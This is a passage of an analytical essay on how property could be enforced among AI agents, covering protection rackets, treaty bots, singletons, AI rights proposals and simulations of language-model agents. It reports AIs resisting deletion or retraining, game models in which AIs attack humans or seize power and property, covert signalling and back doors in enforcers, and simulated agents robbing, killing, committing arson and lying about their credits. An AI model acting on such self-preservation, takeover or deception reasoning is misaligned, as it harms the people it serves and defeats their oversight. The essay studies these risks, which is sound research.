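An enforcer strong enough to stop thieves is also strong enough to rob the people it protects. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models this problem with peasants and bandits. People choose the more profitable occupation, so peasants and bandits end up earning the same.

In the simplest version, a peasant that uses a given fraction of its resources for self-protection keeps that fraction of its output. It keeps the most by using half. If 100 agents have one server each, the model gives 50 producers and 50 thieves. Each producer uses half its server for protection, makes half a unit and keeps a quarter. Each thief also gets a quarter of a unit. Total output is 25 units, compared with 100 if every agent used its whole server for production.

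The producers could protect themselves with fewer resources as a group, for example by sharing a guard. But each member gets only a fraction of the benefit from what it contributes. If a unit spent on shared protection provides four times as much protection as a unit spent alone, a member of a group of three gets back 1.33 units of protection for each unit it contributes. In a group of five it gets back only 0.8, so it would rather protect itself. Self-governing groups therefore stay small. A superorganism might escape this limit, because its members care about the benefit to the whole group.

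Rulers who protect others for profit can force their subjects to pay, which lets them protect larger groups. They hire guards to stop bandits and soldiers to fight other rulers. Konrad and Skaperdas find that such rulers compete by seizing territory rather than by charging less. In their model, this fighting can use up everything that better protection saves.

The contest formula for unowned prizes gives a rough estimate of the losses. If protection raises output from 25 units to 100, and the rulers take the additional 75 as tribute, two rulers would spend a total of 37.5 units competing for it, and ten would spend 67.5. The producers would be left with 25 units, no better off than they were without protection from theft.

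Konrad and Skaperdas found no long-run equilibrium in which self-governing groups survived beside predatory rulers, because small groups have to spend too much per member on defence. They note that their model leaves out the institutions of modern representative democracy. It also assumes that subjects can't easily leave, which was true of most peasants.

An emulation could leave a greedy protector by sending its file to another data centre. Protectors would then have to compete on price, as governments sometimes do for mobile taxpayers. But a protector that controls the hardware can cut the network connection or pause its clients before they leave. Agents would be safer if they kept a recent backup, and the money to run it, somewhere their protector could not reach.

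Another danger is an outlaw firm that robs outsiders on behalf of its clients. Nozick suggests that other firms might unite against it, or that people might boycott its clients. He thinks a boycott would fail if the clients could keep their membership secret. Agents that can create new accounts at will could probably do this.

### Inspectors and treaty machines that rivals share

Rivals that trust no outside protector could build an enforcer together. Shulman proposes this for two distrustful states, each run by copies from a different superorganism, that want to ban some dangerous technology. The same arrangement could protect property:

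1. Each side contributes copies to joint monitoring teams.
2. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and both sides can inspect the information they receive.
3. The teams enter each side's territory to watch and test its inhabitants.
4. Any team member can alert the outside world to a violation, but only through short, public messages.
5. The teams regularly return to an earlier saved state and forget what they have seen.

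The resets and short messages address the problem of private information. B can let inspectors see the flaws in its servers because they can't take the details with them. A disloyal inspector might still use a weekly report of "violation" or "no violation" as a code, but each report could reveal only one bit. Sending a 256-bit key would take nearly five years, and B could change the key long before then.

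The method does not depend on A's inspectors being honest about A, because B's inspectors would have every reason to report it if A broke the treaty. B's inspectors might also make false accusations, and a very short message leaves little room for evidence. The two sides would need a way to check an accusation without exposing the secrets that the short messages protect. The inspectors also can't inspect a data centre that nobody has told them about.

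Shulman says there might be one monitoring copy for each of the other residents. If all of them ran at the same speed, monitoring would take half of the hardware. If monitors watched each resident for only one hour in 20, monitoring would take just under 5 per cent.

A treaty bot can act on a violation as well as report one. *The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) describes it as an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce that agreement. Such a bot could solve the two-year dispute in which a growing agent could not credibly promise to hand over 80 units the next year. The agents would give the bot control of the data centre's output, and the bot would hand over the 80 units. But it would have to remain strong enough to resist the growing agent.

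Assadi objects that one party could hide a flaw or back door in the bot during construction, and that a less skilled party might be unable to design or inspect it properly. In the earlier dispute over a 100-unit data centre, B expected 30 units from war and would get 40 from a 60–40 settlement. If B sees more than a 25 per cent chance that A has planted a back door that would let it take everything, B expects less than 30 units from the settlement and prefers war, even if A is honest.

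B could hire a skilled third party to inspect the bot, though A might bribe the inspector. Each agent could also build half of the bot and let it act only when both halves agreed, but A's half could then veto any punishment of A. If either half could act alone, B's half could punish A without cause. A third, half-independent judge would break the tie, and both sides would have to agree on who built it. Assadi thinks AIs will probably coordinate better than people do now, but not perfectly.

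### A single power at the top

Shulman suggests that many superorganisms could combine their monitoring teams into a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as having a top-level decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. This decision-maker could therefore decide who owns what and enforce the decision against everyone.

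Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A singleton could even be a moral code that tells agents to favour others who follow it, if enough agents adopt it and can detect violations. A machine singleton might do little more than guarantee security, and the agents living under it might hardly notice it.

Bostrom argues that some problems may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist at the top level. These problems include arms races, the race to colonise space and evolutionary competition that leads to a terrible outcome. A partial agreement is fragile because those outside it can outgrow those within. If nine of ten equal powers limit themselves to doubling every eight weeks, and the tenth doubles every four, the tenth will be as large as the other nine combined in about 25 weeks.

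Assadi argues that strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, could in principle stop such competition without a singleton. In the example, the nine could act together against the tenth while it was still small. If defence were strong enough, they could keep what they had even after the tenth outgrew them, though it might still take most of the unowned resources.

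Agents would gain from a singleton only if it took less than they would otherwise lose. In the model of two equal agents with decisiveness at 1, the agents use 10 per cent of their resources for arming when the insecure share is 0.2, and 50 per cent when there is no enforcement. A singleton that ended arming and took 30 per cent in taxes would make agents better off if there had been no enforcement, but worse off if the insecure share had been 0.2.

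Nothing outside a singleton can force it to keep taxes low. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly called war making and state making protection rackets "with the advantage of legitimacy". He thought Europe's rulers had been far more like self-seeking entrepreneurs than parties to a social contract. A singleton would have less to fear than those rulers did. Bostrom notes that when an ordinary state fails, its people may emigrate, its rivals may overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

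It might also last forever. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who can change their minds, but Shulman describes police and armies of billions of copies, regularly reset to their original loyalties. Such a force could preserve a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. The outcome would depend largely on which leader or set of rules the first copies were loyal to.

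Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it, so that one failure would not spoil everything. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force would be dangerous while others remained powerful. One reason, according to the bargaining theory of war, is that a rival that expected to lose all its power to a singleton would have a strong motive to attack before the singleton formed.

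### Enforcement at the speed of light

Distance limits how quickly even a singleton can enforce property rights. Signals can't travel faster than light, and ships travel more slowly. Suppose thieves seize some machines in a colony ten light years from the central government. The government learns of the theft ten years later. If it immediately sends a force at half the speed of light, the force arrives 30 years after the theft.

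By then the thieves may have won. A gang that started with a thousandth of the colony's machines and doubled its holdings every two years would, after 20 years, have as many machines as the whole colony had at the start. The centre would also have had to decide how large a force to send based on a ten-year-old report.

Delay weakens deterrence even if punishment is certain. If a thief values a loss next year 5 per cent less than the same loss this year, a penalty of 200 units in 30 years' time is equivalent to a penalty of about 43 units now. A thief that spends 5 units to take 100, and enjoys the loot for those 30 years, still gains about 52 units.

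The centre could instead station police at every star. The police could respond at once, and regular resets to a saved state might keep them loyal. But they would have to handle new situations on their own, since a question to the centre would take 20 years to answer. For minds running 1,000 times faster than people, that would feel like 20,000 years. Even a message to Mars and back, which can take about 45 minutes, would feel like a month.

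By Bostrom's definition, a government on Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies are within reach. He notes that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government formed after colonists had dispersed might be unable to catch them, because they could keep moving outwards as fast as its ships.

### Institutions for today's AI agents

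Companies and researchers have begun to build much smaller institutions for today's AI agents, mostly to establish who an agent works for and what it is allowed to do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying an agent's actions to a person or company, certifying the agent's characteristics, and giving agents ways to make binding commitments. It also proposes systems for reporting incidents and undoing harmful actions.

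Some of the tools for enforcing property among digital agents already exist. In September 2025 Google published a payments protocol in which users sign a digital record of what their agent may buy. If the agent buys something else, the record can help a bank or court decide who should pay. The record doesn't stop someone from deceiving the agent into a bad purchase that its instructions allow.

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 and launched on Ethereum in January 2026, provides public registers of agents' identities, reputations and independent checks of their work. It gives each agent an identity that others can't forge, as Miller and Drexler's reputation system requires. But the standard notes that an owner can still create fake customers to praise its agent. It also leaves bonds and penalties to separate services, so an agent that has only registered has little to lose by stealing.

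The European Commission proposed a special liability law for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, leaving liability to general laws on contracts, negligence and defective products. Those laws place liability on a person or company. Salib and Goldstein have proposed letting AIs own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits, which would also give the AIs assets that a court could take.

The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties submit in writing. A human arbitrator reviews its decisions. The parties are people and companies, and ordinary courts can enforce the result. A court would have much more trouble collecting from an agent that has no known owner, has posted no bond and has a backup in another country.

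## Whether stronger agents would respect the property of weaker ones

Courts, treaties and protection firms all need strong backers, so no enforcer could stop the strongest agents if they decided to rob a group that could not defend itself. Omohundro expects an agent with a large enough advantage to take everything a weaker one has. The weaker group might be outdated programs, or people, who could one day live entirely off shares, land and savings while AI systems do all the work. Two arguments suggest that powerful AIs would leave such owners alone. One is that the strong gain by trading with the weak, and the other is that each strong agent would fear becoming the next victim.

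### Attack and counterattack under present law

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which might lose a war against them, and whose goals differ somewhat from their owners'. Under present law, such an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the police and courts would take the company's side. To protect its goals, the AI would resist deletion or retraining. If either side attacked, it would want to disable the other permanently, because a survivor could strike back.

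The table gives the payoffs they assume, with the AIs' outcome first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000, a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on their order. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking is better than waiting to be struck, and they accept that other assumptions would produce a different game.

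Threatening AIs with heavier penalties would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might do better. If this right gave an AI 1,500 for obeying an owner who exploits it, and left humans with 3,500, the AI would obey, since attacking would bring it only 1,000, and humans would go on exploiting it. But this peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. AIs would also doubt that the right would last, because humans would gain by withdrawing it.

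### Making peace worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harms them, which companies already have. A contract never to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from dictating terms by threatening damage.

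In one model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This calculation ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that peace required more trades, but this is true only below that rate. With one trade a day, the agents could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but with one a month, they could discount it by only about 0.7 per cent. Distrust has the same effect as discounting. If an AI sees a one-in-1,000 chance after each trade that humans will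 cancel its rights, it can expect only 3,000 units from trading.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, each side will attack if it is sure that the other is about to. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, it does best to trade only if it thinks humans are less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it can tolerate a risk of up to 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. Humans would give up the chance to exploit these AIs, and later, stronger AIs might take this as evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

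Some evidence from human conflicts supports this. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these people lived among neighbours of roughly equal ability, and neither group could have replaced the other with copies of itself.

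Trade could also make AIs so strong that they no longer needed to trade. Rights might then only postpone a war until humans had no chance of winning. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

### When people have nothing to sell

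Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if AIs have nothing to gain from trading with people. People could sell land and minerals for a while, but once the AIs had bought what they wanted, people would have only their labour left to sell.

An AI that was better than people at every job might still hire them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose it could repair a server rack by diverting processors from research worth 50 units, while a person would do the job for food and medicine that cost the AI 10 units. It would pay the person, even if the repair took longer. The AI benefits from human workers when it is short of processors, which they don't need. But if it is short of energy, and keeping a person alive takes more energy than running a robot, it does better to make the repair itself. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive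 to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Cheap AI labour also makes conquest more profitable. Most income in a modern economy pays for people's work, which an invader cannot easily seize. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, 60 from its people's work and 40 from its land and machines. An invader that drove the people out would get at most 40 and lose a trading partner. If AI copies could do the same work for 5 units a year, the invader could replace the population and keep 95. People who lived off their assets would own the things worth taking, and an invader would not need to keep them alive to use those things.

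Weaker agents could still threaten to destroy what an attacker wanted. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt the AIs far more than it hurt people. Like energy encryption, such a system would not protect land or minerals.

### Property as a convention

Assadi thinks people could keep their property even if they had nothing to sell. In his view, owners respect one another's property because each wants the others to respect its own. If a coalition of AIs robbed all humans, each member would wonder whether a later coalition would rob it too. Other agents would work and invest less, so the robbers would also find less to buy. The dispute is partly about whether AIs could rob humans and still keep a working system of property among themselves.

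The more humans own, the stronger the AIs' fear of being next would have to be to deter them from robbing humans. Suppose humans own a share h of all property, and the AIs would divide that share in proportion to what they already hold. The robbery would multiply each AI's holdings by 1/(1 − h). If the precedent also gave each AI an extra chance x of losing everything, that AI would gain on average only if x were smaller than h. A 5 per cent risk is therefore enough to cancel the gain when humans own 5 per cent of everything, but it takes a 50 per cent risk when they own half. A lasting fall in the value of all property has the same effect as an equal risk of losing everything, so a 5 per cent fall would also protect owners of 5 per cent.

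By this reasoning, people would be safer the less they owned. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says he expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, by earning higher wages and investing them. AIs would be most tempted to take people's property earlier, while people still owned nearly everything, although at that stage they might also depend on human workers.

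In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 essay that Assadi cites, Hanson made an early case for giving more weight to whether AIs would accept a shared law than to whether they would share human values. On Assadi's argument, even AIs with very different values would have a selfish reason to accept such a law. An AI that only wanted paperclips might get more of them by working, investing its wages and buying them than by risking a revolution.

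Assadi doesn't think respect for property depends on a human instinct for ownership. He notes that hunter-gatherers make successful hunters share their kills, and ridicule, shun or sometimes even murder those who refuse. If people learned to respect private property without such an instinct, AIs could too. But the example also shows that a group can settle on enforced sharing instead. Assadi would reply that AIs will join the existing property system while people are still useful, and will then be reluctant to risk replacing it.

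### Where the convention would fail

Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon the convention if the benefits of switching to another outweighed the drawbacks, and he discusses three such cases.

The first is a single AI so far ahead of everyone else that it needs no partners and faces no threat from rivals. This might happen if AI improved its own software very quickly. Progress can keep accelerating if software efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Assadi thinks recent figures are about equally likely to fall above or below that threshold, but they come from a period when chips and data were also increasing. Both would be scarce during a sudden burst of self-improvement, so he puts the chance of such a burst at 5 to 10 per cent.

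This exception would also cover a superorganism with millions of members, which would count as a single agent because its members would not fear one another. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AI with broadly human abilities will act as one decision-maker, however many copies of it exist. Their trade argument could still apply to such an AI, but under Assadi's argument it would have no reason to spare anyone.

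The second case is a group of AIs that coordinate almost perfectly. They could agree to rob humans and nobody else, and each could trust the others to stop there. Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate so well, but they might not need near-perfect coordination if they were much better at it than people. Assadi answers this objection with the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man would not understand Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon does not take his cart. The comparison is weak because a state would punish Amazon for the theft.

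Filan points out that people kill animals and take their land, and do not seem to worry that this sets a precedent for AIs. Assadi replies that AIs can negotiate with people, whereas people cannot negotiate with an ant or a pig. Assadi adds that animals also kill one another, so there is no shared rule for people to break. Filan responds that future AIs might coordinate in ways that people could not understand, much as animals cannot understand a contract. Assadi thinks people would still keep the kinds of property they did understand, provided they and the AIs had started out in the same system.

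In the third case, AIs agree that only AIs can own property. This rule has a clear boundary, so it might reassure AIs that their property would not be taken next. Assadi points out that most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to war, and he expects AIs and people to work together in mixed organisations with conflicting interests. He thinks that denying AIs rights would sharpen the division, as slavery did in Haiti, where the new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. Giving AIs rights might remove that grievance, but AIs and humans would still be as easy to tell apart, so the boundary would remain clear.

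### Robbing only the obsolete

Filan suggests that AIs might adopt another rule, taking property only from owners who no longer produce anything. Working AIs would seem to be safe under this rule, and output would not fall, because the victims were producing nothing.

Assadi replies that AIs that are useful today will eventually become obsolete, so a rule that allowed robbing useless owners would threaten any AI that was saving for the future. How much this matters depends on when the AI expects to become obsolete. Suppose it owns 100 units, discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and would get 5 units from robbing humans. If it expects to become obsolete and lose everything in 30 years, that loss is equivalent to about 21 units now, so it should oppose the rule. If it expects to stay useful for 60 years, the loss is equivalent to less than 5 units, so it should support the robbery.

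An AI that could upgrade itself forever would have even less to fear. Assadi says people, or emulations of them, might then be able to upgrade themselves too. Filan thinks this would be harder than upgrading an AI, because designers can build AIs to be easy to upgrade, while human brains didn't evolve for that.

Assadi and Filan also discuss an economy in which the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work and will never become obsolete, while weaker AIs do the other 40 per cent. Assadi thinks that if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answers that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck their own computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs, so the victors would have to rebuild them.

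This gives the best AIs a reason to spare weaker AIs that do useful work. It protects humans only if the weaker AIs see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. If the best AIs could convincingly promise to stop after robbing humans, the weaker ones might accept a share of the proceeds instead of going on strike.

### What the historical cases can show

Assadi's first example is Alaska, where he values non-federal property at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and divide the money. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else's property would then be less secure. But each of the other Americans would gain only about $3,000, and many have friends or relatives in Alaska. Alaskans also work and trade, and they could fight back. Assadi presents the example as a hypothetical, not as evidence.

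War Communism, the Bolsheviks' economic policy from 1918 to 1921, is a real case of mass seizure. The government took over industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. According to Assadi's figures, given in AXRP, industrial output then fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the seizures were not the only cause. More importantly, the victims included the people who grew the food and ran the factories. The case is therefore good evidence that robbing producers reduces production, but little evidence about the effects of robbing owners who produce nothing.

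A footnote by Salib and Goldstein gives an example closer to Assadi's point. The Portuguese Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition arrested the borrower. Robbing one group frightened others, as Assadi predicts. But the Inquisition kept what it seized while Portuguese merchants bore much of the loss, so foreign merchants' fear did not stop the seizures.

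Assadi also notes that conquerors have often let people keep some of their property. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. These conquerors spared people who could pay taxes or help them govern, which supports the argument from trade more than the argument from precedent. It gives owners with nothing to contribute little reason to expect the same treatment.

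The Cherokee case is more difficult for Assadi. President Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, so that they would give up the rest. Many Cherokee did so, but settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Jackson's government later forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars against them became more costly. He does not estimate whether those costs exceeded the value of the land. The settlers' own property remained secure enough for the American economy to grow rapidly. They evidently did not expect to have their own land taken next, which suggests that a society can rob one group for generations and still respect property among everyone else.

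Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of total seizure that clearly benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and Europeans arriving around 1800 found small bands with simple technology and no central authority that could negotiate for them all. Colonists killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and sent most of the survivors to an island settlement, where most of them died, though some Tasmanians have descendants today. Assadi stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system. He expects humans and AIs to share one long before the gap between them is that wide. Tasmania is therefore consistent with his argument, but it shows what can happen without a shared system. The Cherokee did have treaties with the United States, and these failed to protect them.

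### Taking a little at a time

Stronger agents may be more likely to seize part of weaker agents' property than all of it. Assadi accepts that Jefferson's plan to pressure the Cherokee into giving up most of their land was economically rational, though not necessarily just. Filan asks whether AIs might similarly fight a war in which humans lost a tenth of their property. Assadi thinks this would be much more likely if AIs had no property of their own. If AIs took a tenth of what people had left every decade, people would have 59 per cent of their original property after 50 years, and perhaps no single seizure would alarm other owners enough to make them resist.

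Heavy taxes could also make property rights worthless. Salib and Goldstein note that governments rarely tax foreign companies that heavily, even though those companies can't vote. Governments hold back because they want the companies' business, but AIs would not have that reason to limit taxes on people who contributed nothing.

One reckless AI could also start a wider collapse of property rights. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property, after which others have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. Assadi suggests that the others might police a reckless AI to protect the system. They would have to act before the first theft convinced them that the system was already failing.

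### Who would build AIs that own property

Both proposals require somebody to build AIs that can keep their earnings. A company has little reason to pay for training an AI that could then take its wages and leave. Filan has raised this with both Salib and Assadi, and Assadi recalls him suggesting to Salib that such rights might amount to a pause in AI development. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, answers that companies would build AIs that wanted to repay their creators, so rights would reward companies for making AIs whose goals matched their own. Alternatively, the law could give the company a share of each AI's income.

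Filan objects that a company able to make an AI willingly hand over its wages could probably make it respect people's property too. Assadi agrees that rights would add little to human safety if companies could always do this. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align with their makers' wishes, but thinks AIs' values will drift as they design and copy later generations. Property rights would then have to protect people from AIs that no longer cared about them.

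Assadi guesses that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from his first exception, a single AI that can do everything it needs by itself.

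## How language-model agents behave when they can take from others

Assadi, Salib and Goldstein predict how future AIs would treat owners who cannot defend themselves. Researchers can already study a much simpler version of this question by placing several language-model agents in a simulated world, describing its resources and rules in text, and recording how often the agents produce, trade, rob or fight. In some of these worlds the agents never rob each other, while in others robbery makes up nearly all of their activity. The choice of model and the researchers' instructions each account for part of this variation.

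### Nine agents and a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people without a government would live in constant conflict and would escape it by submitting to an absolute ruler. It used nine agents run by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food. Each day it eats 1 unit of food and either farms, offers a trade, robs another agent of food or land, or donates something. Farming produces food equal to the agent's units of land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.

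The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger agent has a slight advantage, and an agent one standard deviation stronger than its opponent wins about 55 per cent of fights. If the victim concedes, the robber becomes its permanent superior, can take from it at will and is supposed to protect it from everyone else.

All four runs with the standard settings ended with every agent under one ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, this took 21 days. At first, robberies made up more than 60 per cent of actions in that run. The table gives averages over 85 runs, including those with altered settings.

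| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | Under a single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trade offers that the other agent accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The fall in robbery resembles what Nozick expected from protection firms, but the rules of the simulation push agents towards a single ruler. Concessions are permanent, whereas real protectors can lose clients. A superior that concedes also brings all its subordinates along. The number of independent agents can therefore fall but never rise.

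Memory had a large effect on how long agents took to accept a ruler. Agents normally remembered their last 30 actions. With the shortest memory, they took more than 90 days on average, apparently because agents that forgot their defeats kept fighting. Dai and colleagues also varied top-p, a setting that restricts a model to its more probable words. At 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted. Close to 1, they sometimes chose actions that did not exist, such as "party" and "inherit". Changing the number of agents to 5 or 15, or changing the aggressiveness and covetousness scores in each agent's instructions, made little difference.

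Ten units of land produce an average of five units of food a day, five times what an agent eats, and a harvest falls below one unit only 10 per cent of the time, so hunger cannot explain the early robberies. The instructions are a likelier cause. Agents were told that they were self-centred and unrestrained by ethical considerations, that successful robbery would often bring more food and a higher social position, and that farming would not improve their position at all. They were also told to rob someone next if they had less than one unit of food.

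The instructions used Hobbes's vocabulary, including "commonwealth", "glory" and "violent death". GPT-3.5-turbo's training data probably included a great deal about Hobbes, so the model may have been continuing a story from that data. Dai and colleagues call the result "structurally Hobbesian" and do not claim that their agents reason as Hobbes thought people do.

### Killing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for food on a grid, for language-model agents. They gave the agents no goal and neither encouraged nor forbade violence. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 by reaching an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy with a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy.

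In a world where energy sources kept reappearing, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami then tested extreme scarcity. They placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and one that immediately killed its neighbour could last about 40. In some trials, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

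| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack after the "game" sentence | Trials with sharing, without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Scarcity seems to have made GPT-4o much more violent, although the two settings also differed in the number of agents and the length of the run. Five of the eight models never attacked, even when not attacking meant an early death. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 do not fit Masumori and Ikegami's claim that larger models were more aggressive.

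Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials per condition, too few for precise estimates. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and in one with it. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. A model that attacks a quarter of the time would have an 18 per cent chance of not attacking in any of six trials. The study's text also contradicts its table on whether the "game" sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash stop attacking or start.

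Masumori and Ikegami checked whether the word "kill" in the instructions invited violence. Agents behaved similarly in preliminary trials that used "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" instead.

Another experiment tested whether agents would die to complete a task. All the GPT-4o agents set out for a treasure when the path was safe, but only a third did so when it crossed a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro set out every time. Enforcement that relies on the threat of destruction may therefore not deter an agent that puts its assigned task before its own survival.

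### When the rules forbid theft

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under a ban on theft. It ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents had to keep up their energy to stay alive, and they held credits they could spend or give away. They had more than 120 tools for actions like voting, writing and sending messages, and others for stealing credits, punching one another or burning buildings. The instructions, the town's constitution and the tool descriptions all stated the prohibitions.

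| Town | Forbidden acts as a share of all actions | Agents alive after 15 days | Confirmed lies about having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.04–4.2%, depending on the model | 3 | 7 |

Agents' crime rates did not predict their survival in the simulation described in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026). The Grok agents committed about 180 crimes and were all dead within four days. The Gemini agents broke the rules even more often, but all of them survived. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke the rules, but they all died because they failed to coordinate.

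The agents' own institutions do not explain the differences either. The Claude agents passed 32 new constitutional articles, but they had committed no crimes for these to reduce. The Gemini agents added 12 articles and kept committing crimes at a nearly constant rate. In *Artificial Leviathan*, robbery decreased when subordinates had to obey a ruler, whereas each agent in the towns could ignore the written laws.

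Only 24 of the 237 forbidden acts recorded in the mixed town were thefts, while 158 were punches and 55 were arson. Becker's model of crime assumes that offenders expect to gain something, and it is hard to see what most of these agents gained. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the acts and the third committed three, so a model's average behavior can be a poor guide to what any one copy of it will do.

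Some models also behaved differently in the mixed town. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions there, compared with 4.6 per cent in the all-Grok town. One of the two Claude agents stole twice, although none stole in the all-Claude town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adopt the norms of those around them. That is plausible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten offences.

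Agents also took credits by fraud. They told their neighbours they had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent one, although the ledger showed they still had some. The Claude agents did this most often. The insecure share includes whatever others can take by fraud, so even the town with no recorded thefts did not have fully secure property.

Promises were unreliable too. Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, only two vote trades went through, and one recipient later returned the payment. No bribe succeeded. In some cases the promised credits never arrived, a small example of the commitment problem.

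These figures come from one run per town, but Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the general pattern held, though the numbers varied. They used cheaper models to save money, so the companies' best models might behave differently.

### Paying to punish

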